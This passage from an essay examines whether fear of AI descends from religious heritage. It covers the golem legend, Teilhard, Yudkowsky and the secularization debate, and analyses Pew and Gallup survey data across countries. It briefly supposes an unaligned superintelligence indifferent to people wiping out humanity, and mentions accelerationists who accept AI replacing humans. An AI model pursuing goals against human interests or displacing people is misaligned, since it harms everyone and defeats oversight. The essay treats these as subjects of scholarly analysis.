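A family tradition would link the legend to AI research more directly. In *The Second Self* (1984), the sociologist Sherry Turkle reported in a footnote that several AI researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) had grown up believing they were descendants of Rabbi Loew. She named Marvin Minsky, Gerald Sussman and Joel Moses. Moses told her that other American scientists, including von Neumann and Wiener, had believed the same about themselves. Morgan Tamplin quoted the footnote in *Robots and Golems* (Tamplin, Miller and Boyarin, 1990), an exchange on an academic mailing list, and asked whether anyone had substantiated it or whether computer science was "appropriating" a mythology.

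The part about Wiener is doubtful. He can't have grown up with such a tradition if he didn't know he was Jewish until he was fifteen, and the ancestor his family did talk about was Maimonides. Moses may have been passing on a story others told about Wiener after *God and Golem, Inc.* made his association with golems famous. Von Neumann at least had a possible source. Collet reports that as a student he took advice from Theodore von Kármán, who was proud of descending from Loew, whom he considered the first genius of applied mathematics, but she doesn't show that the two discussed golems.

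The claim to descent could easily be true and still mean little. Loew lived about twelve generations before Minsky, and everyone has about 4,000 ancestors at that distance (counting some of them more than once), so a rabbi with surviving descendants could have a great many of them among modern Ashkenazi Jews. The important questions are whether the researchers heard about the golem as children and whether it affected their work. Turkle's footnote is only a partial answer to the first, and no answer to the second. A boy who is proud of an ancestor who built an artificial man might well want to build one too, so the tradition would better explain an attraction to AI than a fear of it. Minsky's own example of a disaster, a machine that turns the solar system into computing equipment, does not involve a golem.

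### Teilhard and the Omega Point

Religion clearly supplied the premise for Pierre Teilhard de Chardin, a French Jesuit priest and paleontologist. Moynihan describes him as a stretcher-bearer in the First World War who looked at the moon over the trenches and saw the dead planet that the earth would become. Teilhard believed intelligence would escape this end. He saw all cosmic history as a rise toward greater intelligence, and thought technology was joining human beings into a kind of planetary brain. The next stage would require the "evacuation, pure and simple, of the old mankind". He compared its arrival to a tumor that buds off from humanity, pushes it aside and takes its place.

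Moynihan points out how closely this resembles the talk of "accelerationists", who want AI to advance without restraint and sometimes say they don't mind if it replaces people. He doesn't trace their ideas to Teilhard, and the ideas could have come from Moravec or science fiction. Other writers have a documented link to Teilhard. The biologist Julian Huxley, who popularized the word "transhumanism" in a 1957 essay, knew him and wrote the introduction to the English edition of his best-known book. The physicist Frank Tipler took the term "Omega Point", Teilhard's name for the goal of history, and used it for his own theory that intelligence will fill the universe and eventually resurrect the dead. Tipler presented this theory as a result in physics in *The Physics of Immortality* (1994).

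Tipler acknowledged Teilhard's influence, at least on the name and general idea of the Omega Point. Huxley's friendship with Teilhard makes influence plausible, but it doesn't settle who learned what from whom. Tipler and Huxley both wrote about hope. Teilhard expected the old humanity to disappear and regarded this as progress. A person who feared the same outcome would have had to reject the religious part of his forecast, the assurance that the universe was heading somewhere good.

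### Musk's demon and Russell's Midas

In October 2014 Elon Musk told an audience at MIT that with AI "we are summoning the demon", and compared AI developers to the man in the story who is sure that his pentagram and holy water will keep it under control. People who think fear of AI is religious often quote this, but Musk already had a secular source for his worry. Two months earlier he had publicly recommended *Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom's book on the dangers of AI, and warned that AI might be more dangerous than nuclear weapons. The demon was a vivid way to express this worry to an audience, and the imagery sounds more like a horror film than a sermon.

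Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and co-author of the standard AI textbook, prefers the myth of King Midas, who asked a god to let everything he touched turn to gold and then couldn't eat. In *Human Compatible* (2019), Russell uses the name "King Midas problem" for the difficulty of specifying a goal that captures everything people want. He quotes the warning about the purpose people put into a machine from Wiener's 1960 article in *Science*, and he clearly owes the idea to that article. The myth only illustrates the idea, and Wiener's example of a bottle factory could replace it.

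Such images may still affect the people who hear them. A demon suggests an enemy that hates human beings, whereas Bostrom and Russell worry about a machine that is indifferent to them. If listeners come away afraid of a wicked machine, the religious image has changed what they fear, even though it had no part in the original argument.

### Yudkowsky's break with his parents' religion

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who did more than anyone else to create the movement to prevent AI catastrophe, grew up in an Orthodox Jewish family and rejected its religion. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith quotes him as saying that losing faith in his parents' beliefs "broke my core emotional trust in the sanity of the people around me". Yudkowsky adds that nobody starts to grow as a rationalist until they lose that trust.

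Yudkowsky wrote about religion again after his brother Yehuda died at nineteen. He said he had felt no disbelief at the news because he knew what kind of universe he lived in, while his family had to believe that a benevolent God had killed Yehuda. He thought nobody was in charge of the universe, not that it was evil. His anger made him want to "remake the pattern of a world that permits this". That anger is close to what Geraci calls alienation, and it has more to do with Yudkowsky's hope that technology will defeat death than with his fear of machines.

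Carlsmith connects atheism with fear of AI in an essay on what he calls "deep atheism". Shallow atheism, in his terms, is disbelief in an all-powerful and perfectly good God. A deep atheist also refuses to trust anything else that might take God's place, including nature, tradition and intelligence. Carlsmith thinks this attitude underlies much of the Yudkowsky-inspired worry about AI, and he reconstructs how the attitude leads to the worry.

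If a good God made everything, then whatever exists must somehow be good underneath, and a believer can trust this even when it is hard to see. Without God, something may still turn out to be good, but there is no reason to expect it to be before looking. Yudkowsky also thinks that value is "fragile", meaning that a good future depends on getting many particular things right, so most possible worlds would contain little of worth. Nature supports this gloomy view. Carlsmith mentions the wasps that troubled Darwin because their larvae eat caterpillars alive from the inside.

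The last step applies the same distrust to intelligence. In this view, intelligence helps a mind get what it wants but doesn't determine what it wants. Human beings care about love and friendship because evolution happened to make them that way. A machine that cared only about making paperclips could become cleverer without limit and never see a reason to stop making them. Carlsmith contrasts this with the belief that any mind that is intelligent enough will discover moral truth and act on it. He regards that belief as a remnant of theism because it trusts goodness to influence the world through reason.

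Carlsmith shares some of this outlook but doubts that it justifies as much vigilance as Yudkowsky shows. A careful thinker can trust parents, institutions or natural processes if the evidence supports it, and constant suspicion has drawbacks. Whether a random arrangement of the world is likely to be good also depends on what counts as good. Someone who wants only an absence of suffering, for example, would be satisfied with a universe of sand.

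If Carlsmith is right, religion influenced the fear of AI through Yudkowsky's rejection of it, since he first learned not to trust God and then came to distrust everything else. What he rejected bears on a premise of the argument for fearing AI, that great intelligence can exist without goodness.

This idea is more attractive than well supported. Yudkowsky himself links his loss of trust to his rationalism, and Carlsmith extends the link to AI. In essays from 2008, Yudkowsky recalled that when he was young he had wanted to build a superintelligence as soon as possible, because he assumed that such an intelligent mind would work out what was right and do it. He had already lost his faith in God when he held this view, so that loss was evidently not enough to make him afraid of AI. He changed his mind only after he thought further about where a machine's goals would come from. Carlsmith could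 answer that this change was the move from shallow to deep atheism, but then the important step was an argument about minds, which someone from any background could make.

Other people have reached the same premise by different routes. Carlsmith credits the eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume with the view that reason serves desires it doesn't determine. A Christian can accept the premise without giving up any religious belief, since the Devil is supposed to be highly intelligent and to know what is good. Carlsmith makes this comparison when he discusses machines that might understand morality and not care about it. Atheism doesn't reliably produce the fear either. Steven Pinker is an atheist and dismisses it.

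Influence by rejection is also difficult to disprove. If founders who kept their childhood religion and founders who abandoned it both count as influenced by it, then anyone from a religious family will seem to confirm the claim. Samuel Butler, a clergyman's son who was meant for the church and lost his faith, would count, yet the reasoning in his 1863 letter comes from Darwin. To test the claim, someone would have to compare people who left a religion with people who never had one, among those who know the arguments equally well, and see which group worries more about AI.

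### Turing, Good and a rediscovery

No religious source is known for I. J. Good's idea of an intelligence explosion. In "Computing Machinery and Intelligence" (1950), Alan Turing answered the religious objection that machines can't think because God gives souls only to human beings. He argued that this would limit God's power, and that people who build thinking machines would no more usurp that power than parents do when they have children. When he predicted that machines would take control, he cited Butler's *Erewhon*. Private letters or family memories could still reveal a religious influence on either man, since scientists seldom explain in a technical paper where an idea came from.

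A LessWrong post, *Norbert Wiener's paper "Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation"*, suggests that people can also reach Wiener's main point without his stories. The writer was struck by how much the 1960 article overlapped with the forum's discussions of AI risk, which implies that he or she had learned those ideas elsewhere. One reader's surprise can't show that the whole forum worked them out independently, and some members may well have read Wiener. But the post first quotes the passage about the war game.

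## Does a similar shape show a common origin?

Two people can hold the same idea without either getting it from the other, as may be true of Norbert Wiener and the LessWrong reader who recognized his argument. Yet much of the case for religious roots relies on similarity. For example, Geraci's claim that AI prophecy descends from the ancient apocalypses rests mainly on how closely the two match.

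Scholars who compare manuscripts infer that two copies are probably related if they share a mistake, such as the same skipped line, because two scribes seldom make the same mistake independently. A shared correct reading is weaker evidence. Similar reasoning applies to ideas. Any warning needs a threat and some notion of when it will arrive, so sharing those features with an older warning is weak evidence that a modern one descends from it. A shared feature that the modern argument doesn't need is better evidence.

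### Löwith and Blumenberg on progress

An earlier dispute about progress shaped how this question is argued. In *Meaning in History* (1949), the German philosopher Karl Löwith argued that the modern belief in progress is Christian eschatology with God taken out, a claim known as the secularization thesis. *The Theological Implications of the Philosophy of History* gives a short version of his argument. Greek and Roman historians expected the future to resemble the past. Polybius thought that constitutions change and return in a cycle, and that Rome would fall as Carthage had. The Hebrew prophets and the Christians who followed them thought that history was heading toward a future fulfillment. In 1681 the French bishop Bossuet still wrote world history as the work of providence. Voltaire set out to continue Bossuet's book, and in 1756 he published a history with human reason in God's place.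 But he and his successors kept this expectation of fulfillment. "We are still Jews and Christians," Löwith concluded, "however little we may think of ourselves in those terms."

According to the publisher's summary of Löwith's book, modern interpretations of history are "Christian in derivation and anti-Christian in result". People who believed in progress were proud of having worked out the idea for themselves, so Löwith's history was also an accusation that they had taken it from the religion they rejected.

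Hans Blumenberg, another German philosopher, answered in *The Legitimacy of the Modern Age* (1966, in English 1983). His translator, Robert Wallace, picks out two objections. The first is that progress comes from what people do within history, whereas the Messiah and the Last Judgement come from outside it. The second is that for most of the Christian era people feared the end of the world more than they hoped for it, which gave them little encouragement to build a better future. Blumenberg instead traced the idea of progress to the seventeenth century, when scientists stopped treating Aristotle as the final authority and began to see knowledge as a joint project that would outlast any of them. Writers also stopped treating ancient literature as a model that nobody could equal. Voltaire and others later extended the idea to technology, society and finally the whole of history.

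The first objection also applies to AI, since people build the machines. The second applies less well. Although it is hard to see how Christians who mostly dreaded the end could have passed on a hope, they could easily have passed on their dread.

Blumenberg still had to explain why progress so often looks like eschatology. His explanation was "reoccupation", which *The Genesis of Hans Blumenberg's "Legitimacy of the Modern Age"* describes as giving a declining era's questions the answers of a new age. Christianity told people where all of history was going, so they came to assume that the question must have an answer. When the end failed to arrive, the Christian answer became less convincing, but people kept asking the question. They stretched the modest modern idea that knowledge accumulates until it seemed to reveal the purpose of history. It then resembled the Christian idea because it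 answered the same question.

Löwith and Blumenberg agreed that Hebrew and Christian thinking, in Löwith's words, "brought this colossal question into existence". They disagreed about whether the modern answer was taken from religion. If it was, it should have had religious content from the start. If Blumenberg was right that it wasn't, a limited idea supported by its own reasons should have come first and the grand version later. In the case of progress, the dates favor Blumenberg.

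The dates roughly support him for AI too. I. J. Good published his engineering argument about a machine that designs a better machine in 1959, and Ray Kurzweil wrote about a universe that "wakes up" in 2005. But the order doesn't hold perfectly, because Samuel Butler was already borrowing the language of Revelation in 1863.

### What talk of superintelligence may have inherited

Moynihan applies reoccupation to AI directly. In one parallel, he compares the aligned and unaligned superintelligences that researchers discuss today to two kinds of divine power in late medieval theology. Some theologians had taught that everything in the world has a reason for being as it is. Others, first in Islam and later among Franciscans such as William of Ockham, objected that this limited God, who could have made things differently. They distinguished God's "ordered" power, or how God has in fact chosen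 to act, from God's "absolute" power, or everything God could do. Absolute power was frightening because no human idea of goodness constrained it. Some historians believe that Descartes looked for a truth he couldn't doubt, "I think, therefore I am", partly to escape this fear.

The parallel is striking but poor evidence of descent. Anyone who imagines a mind much stronger than ours will soon wonder what it might do and what would hold it back. The argument for AI catastrophe depends on that question, so the parallel fails the manuscript test. The answers also differ. Ockham trusted God to keep to the order he had chosen, while those who fear AI expect a machine to be unaligned unless somebody works out how to align it.

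Moynihan's better examples of religious leftovers are hopes about AI. Some people expect an aligned superintelligence to find the best answer to every important question, which would end disagreement for good. They want to lock in those answers and spread them across the reachable universe. He compares this to the Christian millennium, a happy age in which nothing more needs to happen. The belief that history has a correct final state does look like a religious leftover, because a person can fear being killed by a machine without holding it.

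The wish to fill the universe with minds may be another case of reoccupation. Earlier believers assumed that a good Creator had already filled the cosmos with life. Astronomers have found no sign of anyone else, so what people once assumed was a fact has become a goal. This case fits unusually well because the question of whether the universe is full of minds stays the same and only the answer changes. Still, someone who thinks that happy lives are good, and that more of them are better, would reach the same goal without theology.

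Moynihan objects to the final solved state on its merits. He argues that people discover their values by revising them, so a value that nobody could revise would be worth little. He quotes the philosopher Isaiah Berlin's remark that some great goods "cannot live together", and wants to make the world "survivable rather than solved". He also worries that people who believe perfection is close will act rashly to secure it. He says the ending of his own 2020 book on extinction may also have stretched a sensible idea to meet a religious need.

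He doesn't think any of this makes the danger unreal. He points out that opponents of climate scientists call them religious fanatics too, and that people who expose "secular religions" usually assume they have no religious residues of their own. He believes that ideas always develop out of earlier ones, which would include the ideas of these critics.

### Hopes that many cultures share

The Bible and the AI forecasts may also resemble each other because both express wishes that people have everywhere. James Hughes calls transhumanism a modern expression of "ancient and transcultural aspirations" in *The Politics of Transhumanism and the Techno-millennial Imagination, 1626–2030* (2012). His examples are the Babylonian hero Gilgamesh, who searches for immortality, the promises of resurrection in Isaiah and Paul, and a Buddhist scripture in which a future Buddha's kingdom has no war or want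 and people live for 80,000 years. Enlightenment thinkers later proposed to achieve the same things through science. In 1769, Denis Diderot suggested that sophisticated machines might have minds.

Gilgamesh is a weak example, since he fails and goes home to his city. The Buddhist text is much better, and it contains more than Hughes mentions. Before the good age, the human lifespan shrinks to ten years, and for seven days people take each other for wild animals and kill with swords. A few hide in forests and caves, then come out and resolve to behave better. So the sequence of decay, slaughter, survivors and paradise exists in a tradition with no creator God and no last judgement, and finding it in a book about robots doesn't show that it came from Revelation.

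Hughes is a transhumanist, so he has a reason to prefer an origin that sounds universal. But he doesn't deny Christian influence, and he accuses some fellow transhumanists of magical thinking. A universal origin is also compatible with Christian influence, since people everywhere may want to escape death while Americans may have learned from church to expect the escape soon and all at once.

Critics can also produce a likeness by choosing what to compare. In May 2011, when a radio preacher had announced the rapture for a particular Saturday, Wesley J. Smith (2011), a consultant to a Christian-leaning bioethics center, told transhumanists that they were in no position to criticize people who believed in it. He listed features that the rapture and the singularity have in common. One was the glorified, immortal body, for which he cited a biologist's prediction that people would one day become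 "pure mental beings". That prediction could at least as easily count as a difference, since a purely mental being has no body, but Smith listed only similarities.

Blumenberg had noticed the same thing about the idea of secularization half a century earlier, remarking that "its productivity seems to be unlimited" (quoted in *historicism as substantiation of*, a 2010 philosophy blog post).

### "Rapture of the Nerds, Not"

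By then the joke that the singularity is "the rapture of the nerds" was old, and believers in the singularity were tired of it. One wrote an angry post called *Will the "Geek Rapture" Nonsense Ever Stop?*, which described the comparison as a smear with no factual basis. Another reply was titled "Rapture of the Nerds, Not". Hughes reprints a list that somebody added to Wikipedia, which gives the usual reasons for rejecting the comparison. It includes two similarities, millenarianism and transcendence, and ten claimed differences.

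Three of the ten differences (rationalism, naturalism and evidence) are about grounds for belief. They are real, since people can check Kurzweil's graphs but not a vision. But they don't count against Löwith's kind of claim. He said that modern people kept the pattern and removed God, so he would expect to find a version without God.

Two more differences are that human beings cause the singularity and that its nature depends on what they do, whereas no one can hasten or prevent Hal Lindsey's rapture. Hughes replies that most believers treat the technology as unstoppable in practice. Kurzweil, for example, maintains that his trends continued through wars and depressions. The point about human action applies more strongly to people who fear AI and want governments to halt it. So does the claim that the outcome is uncertain, although some of them are nearly sure of disaster.

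Another claim on the list is that insiders have no privilege. Hughes disputes this, and thinks most believers expect that they and other "well-wired technorati" will be among the lucky ones who merge with the machines. Hans Moravec wrote that being eaten might be routine for "humans who dally too long on slow Earth". But in forecasts of extinction, insiders die too.

The next claim, that there is no revenge on unbelievers, is true except for Roko's basilisk. The claim that there are no religious trappings is also mostly true, with some exceptions. Kurzweil printed a joke picture of himself as a street prophet, and the Mormon Transhumanist Association openly matches the singularity to the Millennium. The last claim, "no anthropomorphism", is true of a machine that kills people because it is indifferent to them, but much less true of Moravec's "mind children".

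Almost every item fits the fear of AI better than the hope for it. But a list of differences cannot disprove that the fear descends from religion or myth, because descendants differ from their ancestors. A list of similarities cannot prove it either.

### Joachim of Fiore

Some scholars try to connect scripture to Silicon Valley through Joachim of Fiore, an Italian abbot who died in 1202. Joachim divided history into three ages to match the Trinity. The age of the Father was the time of the Old Testament, and the age of the Son was the time of the church. He believed an age of the Spirit was about to begin, in which people would understand God directly. Unlike Augustine, he expected a better age within history, which makes him an attractive source for the idea of progress. Löwith gave him a chapter and added an appendix on Joachim's modern successors. David Noble included him in a history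 of technology as a religious project, and Syed Mustafa Ali has criticized Geraci for leaving him out.

The early part of this line is well supported. In 1780 the German writer Gotthold Lessing looked forward to a "new eternal gospel" and said that some medieval enthusiasts, meaning Joachim's followers, had glimpsed it. Most of these theories lack such an explicit link. But this one leads to German philosophy, and the line Löwith traced, "from Joachim to Schelling", ends in the nineteenth century.

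The rest of the argument relies on resemblance. Advocates match Kurzweil's six epochs to Joachim's three ages: physics and biology belong to the Father, brains and technology to the Son, and the merger with machines and the waking universe to the Spirit. But almost any sequence of six can be grouped into three. The match is also poor at the beginning, because Joachim's first age is full of patriarchs and prophets, while Kurzweil's first two epochs have no people in them. Joachim foresaw an age of peace and understanding, not human extinction, so his scheme might help to explain Kurzweil's optimism but not the fear that artificial minds will wipe us out.

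### An unconscious "prophetic memory"

Another proposal does not rely on intermediaries. In *Prophetic memory* (2026), Amanda Lagerkvist, Blaženka Scheuer and Mark Coeckelbergh argue that AI's public figures unknowingly re-enact the behavior of biblical prophets. The mechanism they use is memory researcher Astrid Erll's "implicit collective memory", a set of patterns that a society repeats without noticing. Farsight, a magazine about the future, calls a similar idea "epistemic osmosis".

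The mechanism is believable, since people pick up proverbs and plots without remembering where they heard them. It also explains why the founders' papers contain so few religious sources, and Lagerkvist and colleagues acknowledge that none of their subjects claims a connection with the prophets. But if both open borrowing and its absence support the theory, it needs some other test.

Their method doesn't show a common origin. They searched for articles that combined AI with words such as "apocalypse", "doomsday" and "end times", then chose the texts that best showed the rhetoric they had in mind, so the material was bound to sound apocalyptic. They also read it generously. When Sam Altman tells an interviewer what "we'll see in the coming years" in the search engine market, they connect the phrase with the Hebrew titles for a prophet, which come from verbs of seeing. They admit that the phrase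 may seem commonplace, but answer that it matters who is speaking. Central bankers also make influential forecasts, however, and that doesn't make them prophets. When the historian Yuval Noah Harari denies being a prophet, they compare him to Amos, who said "I am no prophet". They would presumably have counted it as evidence if he had accepted the title, too.

Their best example also comes from Harari, who warns that AI could turn the universe into "a realm of utter darkness". They compare this to Jeremiah's vision of an empty earth under heavens without light. Harari grew up in Israel, where schools teach the Hebrew Bible, so an echo is quite possible. But he may simply have remembered Jeremiah, which wouldn't require a hidden collective memory. Darkness is also a common image of death.

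Researchers could test the theory by mixing statements by AI executives with forecasts by oil executives, epidemiologists and economists, removing the names and subjects, and asking biblical scholars to mark the prophetic ones. If the scholars picked out the AI statements more often than chance, the theory would have some support.

### Three warnings on one list

A rougher way to test the likeness itself is to score several dangers against a fixed list of eight apocalyptic features. Three come from the biblical scholar John Collins's definition of an apocalypse, which Lagerkvist and colleagues use: a revelation, a supernatural helper and the punishment of the wicked. Four come from Geraci: dualism, alienation, a new world and new bodies. The eighth is nearness in time. Each danger gets one point for a clear match with a feature and half a point for a partial match. Kurzweil's forecast is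 scored too, to check whether the list can detect an apocalyptic pattern.

| Feature | Kurzweil's singularity | AI catastrophe | Nuclear war | Climate change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A heavenly being reveals the future | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Two opposed powers divide the world | ½ | 0 | ½ | 0 |
| The present world deserves to be replaced | 1 | 0 | 0 | ½ |
| World-changing events are near | 1 | 1 | 1 | ½ |
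| A power above humanity carries them out | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| The righteous escape and the wicked suffer | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A better world follows | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| People receive new bodies | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total out of 8 | 5½ | 2 | 1½ | 1 |

The half points are debatable. Kurzweil gets a half point because his two sides are mind and matter. Nuclear war gets one because each side in the Cold War thought the other wicked. Climate change gets one because some campaigners believe that industrial society deserves to end, and another because the damage builds up over decades. A different judge could easily reverse the order of the three warnings, but would have trouble scoring any of them as high as Kurzweil.

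A power above humanity is the only feature for which AI catastrophe clearly earns a point and the other two don't. The argument for AI catastrophe also depends on this feature most, so by the manuscript test, sharing it is weak evidence of descent.

The result depends heavily on which list is used. Thelot's six stages, which run from a soiled world to utopia, all fit the warnings about AI, nuclear war and climate change, so they can't show anything special about AI. For nuclear war, the stages are the arms race, Bertrand Russell's broadcast, the crises over Berlin and Cuba, the bomb, the disarmament treaty and a world at peace. For climate change, they are pollution, the scientists' reports, floods and droughts, runaway warming, clean energy and a green society.

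However, low scores don't rule out religious influence, because a fear could come from Revelation and lose most of its features over time. Equal scores for all three warnings wouldn't help much either. All three took shape largely among people who grew up in countries with a Christian past, and that shared heritage could have influenced them all. A better comparison would use people who know the dangers equally well but grew up with different religions.

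## Does fear of AI follow religious heritage?

If a Christian or Jewish heritage makes people afraid of AI, the fear should be more common where that heritage is strong than in countries such as Japan or India. Robert Geraci looked first at Japan for comparison.

### Shinto, Buddhism and the friendly robot

In Shinto, Japan's indigenous religion, a sacred power called *kami* can be present in trees, rocks, rivers, people and manufactured objects. Many Japanese Buddhists hold that everything shares the buddha-nature, the potential for awakening. Geraci argues that these ideas help the Japanese welcome robots into public life, even though many say they have no religion. In the early days of industrial robots, Shinto priests often performed rites when a factory installed one, and workers offered flowers. In 1928 Makoto Nishimura built a golden automaton for the celebration of Emperor Hirohito's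 accession, and it looked so much like a Buddhist sculpture that some people prayed to it.

Masahiro Mori, a roboticist who also writes on Buddhism, claimed that "robots have the Buddha-nature within them". Geraci warns against reading too much into this. Mori has denied that anyone can be sure a robot will ever be conscious, and in his Buddhism the buddha-nature extends to everything. People in parts of Japan also hold yearly rituals for printing blocks, so a factory rite for a robot doesn't show that anyone regarded the robot as a person.

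Popular accounts draw the contrast much more boldly. MIT Media Lab's *Why Westerners Fear Robots and the Japanese Do Not* quotes Osamu Tezuka, the cartoonist who created the robot boy Atom, as saying of the Japanese that "we accept robots easily along with the wide world about us", without the doubts he saw in the West. He credited this to a religious outlook in which people, insects and rocks are all one. But the historian Kuroda Toshio argued in 1981 that the idea of Shinto as Japan's ancient and independent native religion is largely modern. If he was right, fondness for robots and for this picture of Shinto may have developed together in the twentieth century.

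Geraci's comparison of Japan and the United States also implies that a Christian heritage should attract Americans to AI. According to *Bad Buddhists, Good Robots* (2020), Geraci's *Spiritual robots* (2006) used the idea of disembodied information to explain why Americans prefer AI to robots. This agrees with his account of Apocalyptic AI, whose believers hope to escape their bodies. Yet Americans are among the most worried people in the world about AI. A heritage that can produce either attraction or fear doesn't predict much until someone explains when to expect each.

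### Early tests of the contrast

Christoph Bartneck and colleagues tested the stereotype that the Japanese love robots in *The influence of people's culture and prior experiences with Aibo on their attitude towards robots* (2007). They asked 467 people from seven countries 14 questions measuring negative attitudes toward robots. About half the participants came from universities and the rest from online communities devoted to Aibo, Sony's robot dog. The Japanese were less positive than the stereotype suggests. Americans were the most positive and Mexicans the most negative, so both extremes came from countries with a Christian heritage. Students and Aibo fans don't represent whole nations, but the results fit poorly with the view that Christians fear robots and the Japanese love them.

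People may tell a researcher something different from what they feel, so Karl MacDorman and colleagues (2009), in *Does Japan Really Have Robot Mania?*, added tests that time how quickly people associate words and pictures. They compared staff at an American university and a Japanese one. The Japanese had much more experience with robots, but both groups associated pleasant things more readily with humans than with robots. Both also associated weapons more strongly with robots than with humans, although the Americans had said they found people more threatening.

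Newer work on chatbots gives Geraci more support. *Cultural Variation in Attitudes Toward Social Chatbots* (Dunigan Folk and colleagues, 2025) reports two studies with more than 1,600 participants. Those with an East Asian background expected to enjoy talking to a chatbot more than those with a European background did, and were less uncomfortable with other people befriending one. The difference partly reflected a greater readiness to see human qualities in technology, which is close to what Geraci says about kami. But someone who enjoys talking to a chatbot may still think a far more powerful machine would be dangerous.

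### India's repeating ages

Geraci has since compared the United States with India in *Futures of Artificial Intelligence*. In an excerpt published by an Indian news site, he adds the Cold War to his history of American ideas. He writes that conflict with the Soviet Union caused anxiety in science, popular culture and the churches, but only religious people could see a world-ending war as justified, because they expected God's kingdom to follow. He argues that robotics and AI researchers combined this hope with the technologies of science fiction.

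India is a useful comparison because Hinduism, its main religion, also has stories about the destruction of the world. In these stories the world passes through four repeating ages, and the present one, the Kali Yuga, is the worst and ends in ruin before a good age returns. If any story of a ruined world can prepare people to fear AI, Indians should be fairly worried, but they should be calmer if only the Jewish and Christian kind, with one final judgement, has that effect.

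### Twenty-five countries compared

In spring 2025, the Pew Research Center, an American polling organization, asked people in 25 countries whether the growing use of AI in daily life made them feel more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally concerned and excited. *How People Around the World View AI* (Poushter, Fagan and Corichi, 2025) gives the share in each country who were more concerned than excited, and the table groups these figures by religious heritage. Each country counts equally in the averages.

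| Main heritage | Percentage more concerned than excited | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Christian, English-speaking | US 50, Australia 49, Canada 45, UK 39 | 46 |
| Christian, Latin America | Brazil 48, Argentina 39, Mexico 35 | 41 |
| Christian, continental Europe | Italy 50, Greece 47, Spain 39, Poland 37, France 35, Netherlands 34, Hungary 33, Sweden 31, Germany 29 | 37 |
| Christian, Africa | Kenya 31, South Africa 30 | 31 |
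| Muslim | Indonesia 32, Turkey 26 | 29 |
| Muslim and Christian | Nigeria 24 | 24 |
| Buddhist, Shinto and Confucian | Japan 28, South Korea 16 | 22 |
| Jewish | Israel 21 | 21 |
| Hindu | India 19 | 19 |

At first sight, this seems to support the heritage thesis. Concern averages 39 percent in the 18 mainly Christian countries and 24 percent in the other seven. Those seven include all six of the least concerned countries, and the division accounts for about half of the variation between countries.

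The figures vary more within each group than between the two. The Christian countries range over 21 points, from Germany to Italy, and the others over 16, from South Korea to Indonesia. Germany and Japan are only one point apart, so comparing those two countries alone would suggest that Lutheran and Shinto heritage have the same effect.

The result also depends on what counts as the relevant heritage. Daniel and 1 Enoch are Jewish books, so Israel arguably belongs with the Christian countries. Moving it there leaves a gap of 14 points, but the division then accounts for only 38 percent of the variation. Islam also teaches a last judgement. Moving the Muslim countries and Nigeria as well widens the gap to about 16 points, but it leaves only India, Japan and South Korea in the comparison group, and the division accounts for 28 percent of the variation.

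Israel doesn't fit the thesis well, however it is classified. Its Jewish heritage includes the oldest apocalyptic literature and the legend of the golem, yet 29 percent of Israelis were mainly excited about AI, the highest figure in the survey. A defender of the thesis could attribute this to the country's large technology industry, but that would explain Israeli attitudes by industry rather than religious heritage.

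Concern about AI also doesn't rise with the strength of apocalyptic belief. Evangelical and Pentecostal churches, which tend to take prophecy literally, have large followings in the United States, Brazil, Kenya, South Africa and Nigeria, yet the share of people who are more concerned than excited about AI ranges from 24 to 50 percent across these countries. In mainly Orthodox Greece the share is 47 percent, although Orthodox churches don't read Revelation in their regular services.

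Low concern about AI doesn't amount to the welcome that Geraci describes in Japan. Only 16 percent of Japanese respondents were mainly excited, the median for the 25 countries, compared with 22 percent in both South Korea and Sweden. Most respondents in Japan and South Korea said they were equally concerned and excited. About a quarter of the sample in India gave no answer, as did about a fifth in Turkey and Nigeria. Counting only people who answered reduces the 15-point gap to 13 points.

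### Income, trust, age and experience

Differences in wealth don't explain the gap. Among high-income countries, the share of people mainly concerned about AI averages 40 percent in the Christian countries and 22 percent in the other three (Japan, South Korea and Israel). Among middle-income countries, the averages are 37 and 25 percent. Kenya and India are both poor, and few people in either have heard much about AI, but 31 percent were mainly concerned in Kenya and only 19 percent in India. Religious heritage is one possible explanation for the gap.

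Concern about AI also varies with trust in government. Poushter and colleagues report that 89 percent of Indians, 74 percent of Indonesians and 72 percent of Israelis trust their own country to regulate AI effectively, compared with 44 percent of Americans and 22 percent of Greeks. The same pattern appears within Europe, where heritage varies much less. Concern averages 32 percent in Germany and the Netherlands, where trust in the European Union to regulate AI is highest, and 42 percent in France, Greece, Italy and Poland, where it is lowest. The influence could run either way, since people who already like AI may find it easier to trust whoever regulates it.

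Age can matter more than nationality. In *Concern and excitement about AI*, a chapter of the same study, Poushter and colleagues report that 59 percent of Greeks aged 50 and over were mainly concerned, compared with 18 percent of those under 35. That 41-point difference is nearly three times the gap between the Christian countries and the rest. The 15-point difference between British women (47 percent) and men (32 percent) is as large as that gap.

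People with more experience of the technology also tend to be calmer. In Greece, 52 percent of people who go online less often were mainly concerned about AI, compared with 20 percent of those online almost constantly. In South Korea, people who had heard a lot about AI were twice as likely to be mainly excited as those who had heard a little. But these comparisons don't separate experience from age, since young people are online more, and people who like technology presumably seek it out.

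A country's religious heritage barely changes from year to year, so heritage alone is unlikely to explain a sudden rise in concern about AI. Pew Research Center's *Americans have grown more concerned about AI over time* reports that 37 percent of Americans were mainly concerned in 2021, 38 percent in 2022 and 52 percent in 2023, and the share was 52 percent again in June 2026. The jump followed the release of ChatGPT in November 2022 and heavy news coverage of it. Heritage could still have made Americans quicker to become afraid than other people, but testing this would require a comparison with similar jumps in other countries. Age differences can shift just as fast. The gap between older and younger Americans was already small, and Pew's *Young adults' worry over AI continues to climb* reports that the young have become more worried and less excited.

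News coverage is harder to separate from heritage. The four English-speaking countries are the most concerned group in the table, and they share films, websites and newspapers as well as a largely Christian past. Studies of fiction have found little direct effect on attitudes to AI, but they compared individuals within one country, so they can't rule out differences between countries caused by stories that a country's whole public has heard.

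### The polls of 2026

More recent polls show that people in the West are still unusually worried. *AI Optimism Globally Widespread Despite Uneven Use* (Diego-Rosell, 2026) reports a Gallup survey of 37 countries in which optimism outweighed concern overall, but worry was high in Western countries. A year earlier, Pew had found more concern than excitement. The two polls covered different countries and asked different questions, so their results needn't conflict, but any claim that "the world" fears or welcomes AI depends heavily on how the questions are worded.

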